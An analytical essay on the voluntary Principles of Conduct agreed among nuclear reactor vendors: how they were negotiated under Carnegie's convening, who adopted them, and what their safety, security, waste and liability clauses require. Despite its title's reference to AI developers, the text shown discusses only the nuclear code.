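# The Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct: A Voluntary Code Among Reactor Vendors and Its Lessons for AI Developers

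## What are the Principles, and what gap in nuclear trade rules were they meant to fill?

The Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct (the Principles, sometimes shortened to NuPoC) are a voluntary code for companies that design nuclear power plants and sell them abroad. The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a research institute in Washington, first brought the companies together in October 2008. It announced the finished code on 15 September 2011, about six months later than planned because of the Fukushima accident in Japan. The six principles cover safety, physical security, environmental protection and waste, compensation for nuclear damage, nonproliferation and ethics. They have no legal force. The Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters (2015) wrote in the version they agreed in Seoul that the Principles "create no legal duty".

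The Carnegie Endowment for International Peace's launch announcement, *World's leading nuclear power companies adopt principles of conduct* (2011), gave the number of first adopters as nine but listed ten names. Three were Japanese (Toshiba, Mitsubishi Heavy Industries and Hitachi-GE Nuclear Energy) and two American (Westinghouse and GE Hitachi Nuclear Energy). The others were AREVA of France, Atomstroyexport of Russia, Candu Energy of Canada, the Korea Electric Power Company (KEPCO) of South Korea and ATMEA, a joint venture of AREVA and Mitsubishi. China National Nuclear Corporation and the Korean manufacturer Doosan Heavy Industries helped draft the text, according to the Japan Atomic Industrial Forum's *History* (2020), but neither appears among the adopters. The American company Babcock & Wilcox joined in 2012. Until 2016, when Carnegie suspended the project, adopters met periodically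 to discuss how they were applying the code and to revise it, according to Carnegie's *Nuclear Power Plant Exporters' Principles of Conduct* page.

### How a reactor sale works

A reactor sale involves two companies and two governments. The vendor designs and supplies the plant. The operator, typically an electricity company, holds the licence and runs the plant. The government of the vendor state, whose law governs the vendor, decides whether to license the export. The regulator in the customer state, where the plant will stand, decides whether the site, the design and the operator are good enough.

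The work starts years before any fuel arrives. The customer state needs a nuclear law, a competent regulator and a grid that can reliably supply the plant with outside power. Once the parties sign a contract, the vendor adapts its design to the hazards of the site, prepares the safety analysis, supervises subcontractors and helps train the staff. The operator has prime responsibility for the running plant, but the vendor keeps its knowledge of the design, and the operator may come back to it for safety improvements over the following decades. At the end, someone has to store the spent fuel and dismantle the plant.

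A vendor has the most influence before it signs a contract, while it can still decline to sell. Afterwards, it needs the operator's consent for most things. Under the 2015 text, for example, vendors help identify safety improvements for plants they have supplied, but they make the changes only if the operator requests them and agrees to separate terms.

### The rules in 2008

By 2008 governments had built an elaborate system of rules for nuclear trade, most of them meant to keep buyers from turning civilian technology into weapons. The system rests on a binding treaty, the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons, in force since 1970. Article III bars states from supplying nuclear material, or equipment specially designed to process or use it, to a state without nuclear weapons unless the material comes under safeguards. Safeguards are the accounting and inspections that the International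 Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) uses to check whether nuclear material has been diverted to weapons. The agency concludes a safeguards agreement with each state, and a "full-scope" agreement covers all nuclear material in that state's peaceful activities. Inspectors working under such an agreement check where the fuel is, but they do not assess reactor safety, such as whether the cooling system would survive a flood.

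The Nuclear Suppliers Group adds further conditions. Governments formed it in 1975, after India's 1974 nuclear explosion, to coordinate their guidelines for nuclear exports. It had 45 members according to *Nuclear Suppliers Group & Regimes*, a US government page archived in January 2009, and now has 48, according to Reitmann's *The Nuclear Suppliers Group* (2025). The IAEA's *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of Brazil* (2007) contains the guidelines in force when Carnegie began its work. Under these, a supplier government should approve the export of a reactor to a state without nuclear weapons only if that state has a full-scope safeguards agreement in force and gives formal assurances that exclude any explosive use. The recipient must also accept agreed levels of physical protection and limits on passing the equipment to others. The guidelines contain little on the safety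 of new reactors beyond a sentence in which suppliers "recognize the importance of including safety and non-proliferation features" in design and construction. They contain no conditions on accident compensation or radioactive waste disposal.

The guidelines are not law either. Each government applies them through its own legislation, and the group takes no collective decisions on licences, according to the group's own account, which the IAEA circulated as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026). Members can also agree to exceptions. In September 2008, a month before Carnegie's first meeting with the vendors, they opened civilian nuclear trade with India, on condition that the goods went to facilities under IAEA safeguards. The guidelines still largely omit safety. The Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) require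 a commitment to IAEA safety standards as a condition of supply only for enrichment and reprocessing plants, which can produce material for weapons, and not for reactors.

United Nations Security Council Resolution 1540, passed in 2004, legally obliges every state to adopt and enforce domestic controls against the spread of nuclear, chemical and biological weapons, including controls over related materials. It binds states, so it applies to a reactor company only through the export law of the company's own country. Like the guidelines, it concerns weapons, so a government could comply with it fully and still let its vendors sell to a country with no working safety regulator.

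The Convention on Nuclear Safety, in force since October 1996, was the one binding treaty on the safety of power plants. The Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Convention on Nuclear Safety Text* sets out its broad obligations. Each party must run a licensing and inspection system, keep its regulator effectively separate from bodies that promote nuclear energy, and ensure that the licence holder bears prime responsibility for safety. Parties report to one another at least every three years and answer questions about their reports. The IAEA's *The Convention on Nuclear Safety (CNS)* calls this a "non-coercive peer review mechanism", and the convention provides no penalty for a party that falls short.

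The convention does little to regulate exports. It defines a nuclear installation as a power plant under a party's own jurisdiction. France therefore has these duties for reactors in France, but not for reactors that a French company builds elsewhere. The convention also does not forbid sales to countries that have not joined.

The convention's lack of technical detail was deliberate. George Perkovich and Brian Radzinsky report in the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Nuclear Law Bulletin No. 90* (2012) that participants at a 1991 IAEA conference rejected a proposed technical annex, which governments could have updated without amending the treaty. The United States argued that technical standards were unnecessary and could infringe national sovereignty and reduce the diversity of reactor designs. It also feared that countries would settle on a common standard weaker than the ones their own regulators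 had set.

Detailed standards existed outside the treaty. The IAEA publishes safety requirements and more specific safety guides, which a commission of senior national regulators endorses. They represent wide professional agreement on how to run a safe nuclear programme, but according to the IAEA, countries apply them at their own discretion. A separate 1997 convention on spent fuel and radioactive waste works much like the safety convention, through general principles and peer review among states.

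The last group of rules decides who pays after an accident. The Paris and Vienna Conventions on nuclear liability date from the 1960s, and the World Nuclear Transport Institute's *Nuclear Liability Factsheet* (2026) describes them and the later agreements as sharing the same principles. The World Nuclear Association's *Liability for Nuclear Damage* lists strict liability, which means that victims don't have to prove fault, and the exclusive liability of the operator. Lawyers call exclusive liability channelling because it directs all claims to the operator rather than the vendor. The conventions give victims a clear defendant, but they set no safety conditions for a sale. Channelling also removes one pressure that might otherwise make a vendor careful, the prospect of paying damages to the public.

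Coverage was also incomplete, because countries had joined different conventions or none. Governments had adopted the Convention on Supplementary Compensation as a worldwide regime in 1997, but it entered into force only on 15 April 2015 (WNTI, 2015). Vendors had their own reasons to want these gaps closed. In a 2001 letter, Colin Powell, then US Secretary of State, warned the president that American nuclear suppliers "are exposed to potentially unlimited liability in their foreign businesses" and added that even baseless suits could be expensive to defend (quoted in Nuclear Engineering International, 2015). A vendor could therefore gain directly from insisting that its customers meet a higher standard on liability, while a direct gain is much less obvious for safety or waste.

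### The case for a code among companies

At the launch, Jessica Mathews, then president of the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, said that few binding international rules governed nuclear exports apart from those against proliferation, according to Carnegie. She also said that existing agreements applied to states and did not explicitly cover private companies. The treaties and guidelines support both points. Vendors had to obey the law at home and in the customer state, but international law left many decisions to governments and the companies' own judgment, including whether a particular country was ready for a reactor at all.

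Those decisions seemed likely to become more frequent. JAIF's *About NuPoC*, the initiative's own account, describes a market in which some countries were expanding their nuclear programmes and others wanted their first reactors. New vendors were entering, and established ones were rebuilding their teams and supply chains to meet expected demand. According to JAIF's *NuPoC as Corporate Responsibility*, some of the prospective buyers and sellers had little or no experience with nuclear power. The World Nuclear Association's *Good Practice in Nuclear Exports* puts the potential trade in fuel, reactor systems and components at $40 billion a year.

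By 2012, when Perkovich and Radzinsky set out the rationale for the code, the boom had become doubtful. Cheap gas and coal undercut nuclear power in most countries, the financial crisis had restricted funding, and Germany was phasing out its reactors. They expected competition among vendors to become fiercer than ever, since every company was looking for new markets and some newcomers had access to more capital than the American and European firms.

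A reactor sale raises questions of safety, security, waste, liability and weapons, and Perkovich and Radzinsky argued that no single regime dealt with them all. A comprehensive treaty might have done so, but governments guarded their right to regulate nuclear energy within their borders. Even after Fukushima, when the French president Nicolas Sarkozy called for binding safety standards, most states were unenthusiastic. Perkovich and Radzinsky also worried that vendors might cut corners to lower costs and win contracts, and that a vendor that suspected its rivals of this would relax its own standards. If all the major vendors publicly accepted the same conditions, each would have less reason to suspect the others.

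Perkovich directed the nuclear policy programme at Carnegie, the outside body that brought the competing vendors together, and Radzinsky coordinated projects there, so their article is an advocate's account. Anyone can check the parts about fragmented rules and reluctant governments against the treaties. The fear of a race to the bottom has less support. They name no vendor that had lowered its standards to win an order, and they credit the industry with a long record of quality. They offer the fear as a concern, and it is a plausible prediction about how companies behave in a tight market.

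They also concede that states broadly agree on what safe nuclear power requires, and that the difficulty is getting every country to put it into practice. More written rules would not obviously help with that. The Principles mostly collect existing good practice, but they are new in having vendors apply it. The Convention on Nuclear Safety leaves states to decide whether to join. Under the Principles, a vendor expects its customer's government to be an active party to the Convention, or to have signalled that it will become one before the plant starts up, and the vendor is supposed to look into this before signing a contract.

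The Principles are a form of industry self-regulation, in which competing firms set rules for themselves and apply them without legal compulsion. JAIF points to earlier efforts in the oil and gas, apparel and pharmaceutical industries. The Principles do not fit this definition perfectly, because Carnegie started the process and independent experts wrote the first draft. A common code offered the vendors a better reputation and also gave them a collective voice. They had no international association, while the operators had one and were far more prominent in international debates.

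The main incentive, however, was reputation, which reactor vendors share to an unusual degree. Perkovich and Radzinsky thought that another severe accident, especially one with more deaths than Fukushima, could leave nuclear power rarely used, and this would hurt every vendor, no matter which one had built the plant. Each company therefore has a stake in how carefully its rivals sell. Sharing a reputation also tempts companies to free ride, which means benefiting from the good name that a common code earns the industry without following the code themselves. For instance, a company might take an order that a more scrupulous competitor has turned down.

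## How did competing vendors agree on a text?

A vendor gains little from a common code if its strongest rival stays out, and Carnegie tried to bring in every company selling reactors abroad. In 2008 it recruited experts in safety, security, nuclear law and nonproliferation. They met a handful of interested industry representatives to discuss whether exporters should have a code and what it might contain. Carnegie then approached the other companies through its contacts and its offices abroad. In their article for the OECD Nuclear Energy Agency, Perkovich and Radzinsky write that Carnegie eventually persuaded every company then marketing or preparing to market nuclear power plants to send representatives.

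The vendors and the experts first met in October 2008. JAIF counts seven rounds of talks over the next three years, in Brussels, Tokyo, Washington, Paris, Toronto, Seoul and Brussels again. Perkovich and Radzinsky say the group met roughly every three months, which would make about twelve meetings, but they also call the October 2010 meeting in Seoul the sixth. That matches JAIF's count and puts the rounds nearly five months apart. Perkovich and Radzinsky also list Moscow and Pittsburgh as venues, which hosted the first two review meetings after the launch.

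### How the text took shape

The experts led the early discussions of good practice and international standards, and turned them into a first draft. At each meeting, the vendors argued over the draft, proposed and rejected wording, and produced a revised text to start from at the next meeting. Between meetings, Carnegie's staff and the experts discussed the latest version with each company separately, asked what still troubled it and looked for ways around the problem. A company could therefore raise an objection without doing so in front of its competitors.

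Richard Meserve, a former chairman of the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, and Jukka Laaksonen of the Finnish nuclear regulator, STUK, oversaw the principle on safety. Frank Saunders, a vice president of the Canadian nuclear operator Bruce Power, oversaw the one on physical security. Jacques Bouchard, a former senior official of France's atomic energy commission, oversaw the one on the environment and spent fuel. Perkovich and Radzinsky name no leader for the other three principles, but the panel had specialists in each subject. Omer Brown and Nathalie Horbach were nuclear lawyers, Pierre Goldschmidt had been the IAEA's deputy director general for safeguards, and Gare Smith of the law firm Foley Hoag specialised in corporate social responsibility.

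According to Perkovich and Radzinsky, the experts' standing persuaded the companies that the initiative was serious. Nobody on JAIF's list of experts, which also covers advisers to the later reviews, was from a Russian, Chinese or Japanese institution, although companies from all three countries took part in the drafting.

The experts picked out the existing IAEA standards they thought most relevant to exports, so the vendors seldom had to invent a technical standard together. Mostly they had to decide whether to apply an existing one when choosing customers and designing plants, which is much easier for competitors to negotiate.

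Where possible, each company sent its general counsel or chief nuclear engineer, who could follow the legal and technical detail. Because these delegates had debated the wording themselves, they were more inclined to defend it within their companies, and they later took the lead in explaining the Principles to their managers. Some had arrived knowing voluntary codes well, while others dismissed the whole idea. Even with interpreters, language barriers sometimes made the discussion slow and tedious.

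ORS Impact's *The William and Flora Hewlett Foundation's Nuclear Security Initiative* (2015), an evaluation of one of the project's funders, calls the negotiations "strenuous". One grantee told the evaluators that people in industry used to regard nonproliferation advocates as radicals, and that the discussions had changed this. The 35 interviews were with the foundation's staff, grantees, advisers, other funders and experts in the field, so the remark is an outsider's impression of the industry.

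The drafters needed a document that outside sceptics would find credible and that senior managers in each company would be willing to sign. The experts sometimes accepted less than ideal phrasing so that everyone could agree, while Carnegie kept insisting on particular standards that it thought the document needed for credibility.

The vendors also had a commercial reason to set conditions their customers could meet, since each country that fell short was a lost sale. Perkovich told reporters that the companies were careful not to write a document that many countries could not comply with, according to AFP's *Nuclear plant firms adopt landmark code of conduct* (2011). He said this was the reason for the long "back and forth".

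The vendors may not have bargained the text down to very little, since at least two early readers thought it asked too much. Jo and Shin (2011), in *Voluntary Code of Conduct for Nuclear Export Control by Private Sector*, called the requirements "somewhat excessive" for private firms. Both worked at South Korea's institute for nuclear nonproliferation and control. They argued that several requirements, such as making a customer's membership of international conventions a condition of sale, were properly the business of governments. They wanted some obligations modified or lightened, and warned that the code could hinder business. They did not speak for KEPCO, the Korean vendor, which had adopted the Principles the month before.

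Agreement was uncertain for the first year. The Sloan Foundation's grant record *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2009) describes remarkably good progress, with the caveats that the group needed at least another year and that the project "is not guaranteed to succeed", though success seemed likely by then. The foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2010) lists draft sections on all six subjects. The negotiators had largely finished by the Seoul meeting in October 2010, and the vast majority of the companies most involved had informally promised to adopt the result. The companies began their final internal reviews that autumn, hoping to adopt the text by the end of the year and announce it in the spring.

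### Why Carnegie set up the talks this way

Reactor vendors compete for a small number of very large contracts, often with their governments' support, and a proposal from any one company or country would have invited suspicion. According to the Carnegie Endowment's summary of the launch, Mathews said at the event that Carnegie's independence had reassured the companies that nobody was trying to undermine other countries' nuclear industries. Carnegie took no position for or against nuclear power, but Perkovich and Radzinsky say it took time to convince the participants that it was impartial.

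Carnegie was more clearly independent of the vendors than of the US government. The Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2009), the record of a $1.1 million grant to Carnegie's nuclear policy programme, describes Carnegie as a primary adviser to the Obama administration on its strategy for negotiating with Iran and says it would carry out projects requested by the US departments of State, Defense and Energy. A Russian or Chinese company could reasonably have worried about this, but Russia's Atomstroyexport still adopted the Principles.

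Funding could also have compromised the convener, but Carnegie got most of the project's money from private American foundations. The Hewlett Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2008) records $100,000 for the first year. In 2009 the Sloan Foundation put the project's estimated cost through 2010 at $530,000 and contributed $250,000, and it gave another $250,000 in 2010. The Sloan Foundation's *Carnegie Endowment for International Peace* (2011) records a further $125,000 for work after the launch, such as briefing governments and helping the vendors create an independent secretariat. Carnegie also used its own funds.

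World Nuclear News' *Reactor vendors sign up to code* reports that the vendors paid only their own expenses and that the negotiations involved no other industry or government money. The negotiations did receive some industry help in kind. JAIF thanks Bruce Power and the law firms Foley Hoag and Sidley Austin for generous contributions of expertise and services. Bruce Power runs reactors but does not export them, so its interests were closer to a customer's than to a vendor's.

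Carnegie and the vendors kept governments out of the drafting. Governments were concerned for their sovereignty, as usual, and both governments and companies were wary of joining a process that might look like an attempt to replace regulation with something softer. Perkovich and Radzinsky contrast this with voluntary initiatives that began with official encouragement. For example, the Clinton administration spurred the creation of the Fair Labor Association in the apparel industry, and the World Bank Group's International Finance Corporation led the development of the Equator Principles for lenders.

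No government negotiated as a party, but Carnegie kept the vendors' governments informed at every step. Several officials later endorsed the document in public, including Daniel Poneman, the US deputy energy secretary, and Cheol Ho Yun, president of the Korea Institute of Nuclear Safety. Carnegie's summary of the launch described Laaksonen as the head of the Finnish regulator, so a serving regulator had helped to lead the work on safety.

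Carnegie also kept the talks confidential. Participants could speak frankly without worrying that outsiders would misinterpret them, which must have helped companies that were unsure about the idea. But the public could not see which demands the vendors had struck out or who had objected, so most of what is known about the bargaining comes from Carnegie itself.

Competition law posed a more technical problem. The companies taking part made up most of the world's reactor exporters, and competition law generally forbids rivals to fix prices, divide up customers or agree not to supply someone. A discussion of which countries are ready for a reactor could easily drift towards an agreement not to supply some of them. Carnegie and the companies drew up guidelines that confined the talks to matters of broad public interest and excluded commercially sensitive information. Foley Hoag acted as competition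 counsel, and its lawyers attended every vendor meeting, according to JAIF.

The same concern may explain some features of the Principles. The 2015 text has each vendor "independently make a reasonable judgment" about a customer's liability law, so the vendors never decide together whether a country qualifies. Ariel Levite, who presented the Principles at the launch with Perkovich, told AFP that "this is not a denial regime" and that its purpose was not to exclude anyone. A joint list of unacceptable customers would have been hard to defend under competition law, though neither the text nor Levite gives that as the reason.

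The group also had to agree on a title. During the negotiations, the Sloan Foundation was still funding a "voluntary Code of Conduct", the usual English term for such documents. Several participants wanted a title with much the same meaning in every language, and in some of their languages "code" means a legal agreement. The group therefore chose "Principles of Conduct", although English speakers, including Carnegie's own staff, kept calling it a code.

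The vendors agreed to a text that had no legal force and left each company to design its own internal procedures, which made it much easier to sign. A company that fell short of a clause it disliked risked some embarrassment but no penalty. The funders had hoped for something closer to law. In 2009 the Hewlett Foundation expected Carnegie to help finalise the code and "begin to develop enforcement mechanisms and follow-on legislation". The Sloan Foundation hoped that each company would write the code into its own rules of business conduct, which would make it "essentially mandatory".

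### Fukushima and the launch

On 11 March 2011, two weeks before the planned announcement, an earthquake and tsunami crippled the Fukushima Daiichi plant in Japan. Carnegie soon realised that a new code might look like a hasty attempt to repair the industry's image, and the announcement was postponed to September. Eco-Business' *Nuclear plant manufacturers developed Principles of Conduct* attributes the delay to added safety provisions. According to Perkovich and Radzinsky, the worry about appearances came first and the group considered revisions afterwards. Their version is more convincing because it is less flattering to the project they ran.

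They place the meeting on revisions in the summer of 2011. The Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters date the first final text to 20 May 2011 in Brussels. The last round on JAIF's list was also held in Brussels, so this was probably the same meeting. The companies added wording on designing and building plants so that operators could prepare an adequate emergency response, and updated the references to IAEA documents, including a newly revised standard on reactor design. A representative of the World Association of Nuclear Operators, the operators' own safety body, spoke about how vendors and operators could work together on matters of public concern.

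The changes were modest. If the May date is right, the companies agreed to them about ten weeks after the accident, when investigators were still working out what had gone wrong, so the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace claimed only that the text reflected "initial lessons". In late 2012 the companies were still following the investigations and considering further revisions.

Carnegie launched the Principles on 15 September 2011 at a press conference in its Washington offices, and they took effect immediately. Nuclear Monitor's *Carnegie endowment as PR-firm for nuclear industry*, from the anti-nuclear group WISE, dismissed the document as a voluntary promise to obey existing laws and guidelines. It also raised the question of whether the industry was starting to move away from treaties and state law towards regulating itself. The same suspicion had made governments and companies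 cautious about taking part.

The criticism is only partly fair. The promise to comply with export laws adds little, but under the Principles, vendors are also supposed to examine a customer's safety regulator and waste plans, which export law mostly did not require. The project also did not begin as a response to Fukushima, since the Hewlett Foundation had funded it in November 2008. But public image was certainly one of the vendors' motives. Eco-Business reported that sources at the manufacturers called the declaration "beneficial to sales" because it would reassure countries planning their first reactors.

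### Who drafted the text and who adopted it

JAIF names eleven companies that took part in the drafting. Nine of them were among the first adopters, counting Atomic Energy of Canada Limited and its successor, Candu Energy, as one company. The other two, China National Nuclear Corporation (CNNC) and Doosan Heavy Industries, did not adopt the Principles. ATMEA was the only first adopter that JAIF does not name as a participant in the drafting.

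ATMEA's absence from the drafting probably explains why Carnegie announced nine companies and then listed ten. Whoever wrote the announcement may not have counted a joint venture of two other adopters as a separate company. Westinghouse (2011) repeated the figure of nine in its press release, and World Nuclear News printed it beside a list of ten names. Lynch (2011), in *Nuclear Power Companies Adopt 'Landmark' Code of Conduct*, counted ten manufacturers. Eco-Business also counted nine, but it included ATMEA and left out GE Hitachi. Ten legal entities adopted the Principles on the first day, and Carnegie has not explained its figure of nine.

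The number of companies that dropped out is less clear. Perkovich and Radzinsky write that "all but one of the original participants" adopted the text, but two companies, CNNC and Doosan, are missing when JAIF's two lists are compared. The word "original" may explain the difference, because Carnegie expanded its list of companies as the talks went on. If CNNC was there from the start and Doosan joined later, both accounts are true. The 2009 Sloan Foundation record, which lists vendors from China and Korea in the first year, and AFP's report that CNNC took part in "early talks" offer some support for this. However, the Korean vendor could have been KEPCO, and neither source gives the date Doosan joined. Perkovich and Radzinsky may also have left Doosan out because it mainly makes reactor components, while KEPCO leads the sale of Korean plants.

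CNNC's absence mattered more, since it left China's main nuclear company outside a code that was supposed to cover all the major exporters. The launch-day claim that all the leading vendors had adopted the Principles was therefore too strong. AFP reported that CNNC had not adopted the code but gave no reason, and the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace gives none in its own accounts. CNNC may have objected to the text, or its managers or its government may not have approved it in time. At the launch, Eco-Business reported that Chinese companies hoping to export reactors were expected to sign shortly, but Carnegie's final list of adopters, dated 2016, contains no Chinese company. Doosan is not on the list either.

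## What does the code ask a vendor to do?

The version in force from 1 January 2015 has a preamble, six principles with 49 numbered clauses, and two appendices. Appendix A belongs to the principle on nonproliferation, and Appendix B lists more than thirty treaties, IAEA standards and other documents that the clauses cite. Perkovich and Radzinsky compare the Principles to a checklist for a vendor designing a plant, negotiating a contract or dealing with a customer, and consider the text more technically detailed than similar codes in other industries. By July 2012 the adopters had noticed that the detail confused their non-technical staff.

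### How firm the promises are

In the preamble, the Nuclear Power Plant and Reactor Exporters promise "good faith efforts" to follow the six principles. The document has no legal force, and they present it as their "genuine aspiration". They accept that the customer state has final responsibility for regulating the plant, so a vendor's opinion of a country does not replace its regulator's decisions. They tell their customers, suppliers and subcontractors about the Principles and recommend that they cooperate, but those companies make no promises.

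Within these limits, some clauses are much firmer than others. Here are the vendors' promises on subjects other than nonproliferation, roughly from firmest to weakest.

| Wording | Clauses | Stage | What the vendor promises |
|---|---|---|---|
| "commit to", "will" | 1.5–1.6, 2.1–2.4 | Design and export | To supply a plant with certain features |
| "undertake to" | 6.1–6.9 | Throughout | To meet standards of business conduct |
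| "reasonable judgment" | 1.2–1.4, 2.5–2.8, 3.1–3.2, 4.1–4.3 | Before the contract | To assess the customer state and be satisfied with it |
| "expect" | 1.1 | Before the contract | To look for membership of the Convention on Nuclear Safety, or a stated intention to join |
| "will address" | 1.7 | In the contract | To settle who is responsible for each safety task |
| "agree to" | 1.8–1.10 | After delivery | To help improve plants already supplied, and to carry the lessons into new ones |
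| "will seek to" | 3.3–3.6 | Design and contract | To try to reduce waste and plan for it |
| "will undertake, as specifically agreed" | 3.7–3.9 | By agreement | To cooperate on environmental protection and waste |
| "may provide, if requested" | 1.11, 2.9–2.12 | On request | To offer advice, if the customer wants it and the two sides agree terms |

Thirteen of these 44 clauses concern the customer's country rather than the vendor's own product or behaviour, and all thirteen apply before the vendor signs a contract. For twelve of them, the vendor has to reach a "reasonable judgment" that the country meets or will meet a condition. A vendor that investigates honestly but turns out to be wrong has still kept its promise. It does not have to publish its reasoning, and the code assigns nobody else to review it.

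The Principles also imply, but never state, that a vendor should refuse some sales. A vendor that cannot reach the required judgment cannot sign the contract without violating them.

### Safety

Principle 1 is the longest. Under clause 1.1, the vendor expects the customer state to be an active party to the Convention on Nuclear Safety or to intend to become one before start-up. The text does not define "active", but a government that joined and never filed a report would presumably not count.

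Clause 1.2 requires the country's laws, regulator and safety organisations to exist or be under development in line with an IAEA guide for countries starting a nuclear programme. The customer state supplies the evidence, which can be an independent review, such as one by the IAEA, or the government's self-assessment. Clause 1.3 requires enough industry to support the plant over its life, including a reliable electricity grid, or a credible plan to have this in place before operation begins.

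Clause 1.4 is stricter about timing than the other conditions in Principle 1. A country can meet those with a promise or a plan, but under Clause 1.4 it must already have considered severe accidents and international operating experience when it chose the site. This is because a government can pass a law while the plant is being built but can't practically move the plant.

The vendor's firmest commitments concern the plant itself. Under clause 1.5, the plant's design follows the IAEA's safety requirements and the customer state's regulations, and includes provisions for managing a severe accident. The vendor gives only "due consideration" to the IAEA's more specific safety guides. It also holds its suppliers to its own quality assurance rules. The technology must be proven reliable, either in operation or through tests and analysis, before the plant starts up, so a vendor can sell a design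 that nobody has built. Under clause 1.6, the vendor exchanges information with local scientists to adapt the design to extreme hazards at the site.

Under clause 1.7, the vendor and customer should use their contract to assign clear responsibility for each of eight tasks, including managing construction and subcontractors, training the customer's staff, and writing procedures for emergencies and severe accidents. Clear assignment matters in a project with hundreds of subcontractors, where each company can easily assume that another is checking a weld or a valve.

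One of the eight tasks is to provide safety documents and analysis at least as rigorous as those the vendor would prepare for a plant in its own country. Perkovich and Radzinsky expected the public to ask whether exporters were as careful abroad as at home, and this clause answers that question more directly than any other in the code. But it applies only to the documents and analysis. Clause 1.5.1 commits vendors to "consistent, high safety standards" for the plant itself, but leaves open whether a vendor may export a design that its own regulator would no longer license.

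After delivery, the vendor needs the operator's consent to change the plant, but under clause 1.9 it builds essential safety improvements into the new plants it offers. Before start-up, it tells the customer about the benefits of contact with other operators and of a review by the IAEA or the World Association of Nuclear Operators, though the customer does not have to arrange a review. Under clause 1.11, the vendor may advise on choosing a site, training local workers, planning for emergencies outside the plant and informing the public, if the customer asks and agrees terms. First-time buyers need this help most but may be least able to tell what to ask for.

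### Physical and cyber security

Much of Principle 2 depends on the "design basis threat", a term the Principles use but don't define. It means a government's description of the attackers that a plant's defences must be able to stop. The description typically covers how many attackers to expect, what weapons, vehicles and computer skills they might have, and whether an employee might help them.

The state has to write this threat description because it has the intelligence about who might attack and decides which threats the operator must handle and which are a job for the army or police. The vendor needs the description early because it affects where the designers put backup generators, how far apart they place duplicate safety systems and how they isolate the control computers from outside networks, all of which are expensive to change once construction has begun. Under clauses 2.3 and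 2.4, the vendor works with the customer to build the state's threat description into the design. Under clause 2.5, the vendor judges before signing that the state has given it enough information to finish the design, or will do so in time and in good faith. The state's analysis should consider the plant's location, conditions in the region and possible cyber-attacks.

Dangers differ between countries, so a vendor could not sensibly use one threat description for every customer. But if a government's analysis underestimates the threat, a vendor can follow clauses 2.3 and 2.4 exactly and still deliver a poorly protected plant. The only safeguard is the judgment under clause 2.5 that the analysis takes account of international standards.

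Clause 2.2 requires security features to be compatible with safety and emergency response. Security and safety can conflict because a locked door that delays an intruder may also delay an operator who has to reach a valve during an accident.

The vendor also judges whether the customer state has joined, or will join in a timely fashion, the UN convention against nuclear terrorism and the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material with its 2005 amendment. The amendment extended the latter convention from material in international transport to nuclear plants and material within a country. According to Perkovich and Radzinsky, some advanced nuclear states had not ratified the amendment in 2012, and the necessary legislation had stalled in the US Senate. American vendors were therefore supposed to look for a commitment from customer states that the United States had not yet made.

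Clause 2.8 adds a national legal framework for security, including a response force suited to the design basis threat. Clauses 2.9 to 2.12 cover plant operation, such as training and testing guards, limiting their use of force, respecting human rights and practising with the police. The vendor may advise on these on request, but it doesn't promise an outcome.

### Spent fuel, waste and the environment

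Before signing, the vendor judges whether the customer state has a legal framework for nuclear waste or will have one "in a timely manner". The framework should include a credible strategy or plan for managing spent fuel, dismantling closed plants and disposing of all radioactive waste (clause 3.1). The state should also have joined the international convention on spent fuel and waste, or otherwise apply its principles (clause 3.2).

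These conditions are easier to meet than they look. The code sets no date for "timely", and a country can satisfy clause 3.2 without joining the convention. Demanding much more would have been hard. In 2015 no country had opened a permanent repository for spent fuel from power reactors, so a vendor that insisted on a working one could not have sold a plant anywhere.

Under clauses 3.3 to 3.6, vendors seek to design plants that produce less waste and environmental damage, store spent fuel safely on site and are easier to dismantle. They also seek to address the customer's management of spent fuel and waste in the contract. The code uses softer language for all of this, although on-site storage and ease of dismantling are largely within a designer's control. Clauses 3.7 to 3.9 cover further cooperation with governments and customers, but only "as specifically agreed". They include a precautionary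 approach to the environment, which in the UN's Rio Declaration means that scientific uncertainty is no reason to delay cost-effective measures against serious harm.

### Compensation after an accident

Before signing a contract, the vendor judges independently under Principle 4 whether the customer state has a law giving the public adequate and prompt compensation for a nuclear accident, or will have one in force before fuel is delivered. The vendor signs only if one of these is true. A building site cannot cause a nuclear accident until fuel arrives. Fuel delivery is the earliest fixed deadline for any condition that a country may still meet after the vendor signs. The others are due when the plant starts operating or have no deadline.

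The country can meet the condition with a national law that has the features in clause 4.1, a treaty relationship with the vendor state under the Vienna or Paris Convention (clause 4.2), or the protection of the Convention on Supplementary Compensation (clause 4.3). A vendor needs only protection equivalent to one of the three. The American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *Supplier Community Approach* puts treaty membership at the end of a single list of components, which makes the principle look more demanding than it is.

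The national law described in clause 4.1 has adequate liability limits, a state guarantee, and a single court with jurisdiction over all claims. It covers injury, property and environmental damage, lost income, and the cost of preventive measures. It does not reduce payments through strict reciprocity, a rule under which a country compensates foreign victims only if their own country would do the same. Above all, it channels every victim's claim to the operator, who is liable even when not at fault.

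Channelling helps victims because they don't have to establish who was at fault. Suppose a pump fails, the reactor overheats and radioactive material escapes. Under ordinary law, a farmer downwind might have to work out whether the pump maker, the reactor designer, the builder or the operator was to blame, and then prove it. The OECD Nuclear Energy Agency's *Exposé des Motifs of the Paris Convention* (2020) says victims would probably find this very difficult. With channelling, the farmer sues the operator and only has to show that the accident caused the loss. Having one court hear all the claims also makes it easier to share limited funds fairly.

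The vendor benefits because the farmer cannot sue it. Exempting builders and suppliers was intentional from the start, and the agency lists it among the three main objectives of the Paris regime. IAEA's *The 1997 Vienna Convention on Civil Liability for Nuclear Damage* describes how suppliers in the early years of nuclear power were reluctant to deliver fuel and equipment that might expose them to unclear and possibly unlimited claims. Channelling also makes better use of insurance. Insurers can offer only limited cover for a nuclear accident, and if every supplier needed its own policy, they would have to split that cover among many companies. When only the operator is liable, insurers can commit all of their cover to the operator, which leaves more money for victims.

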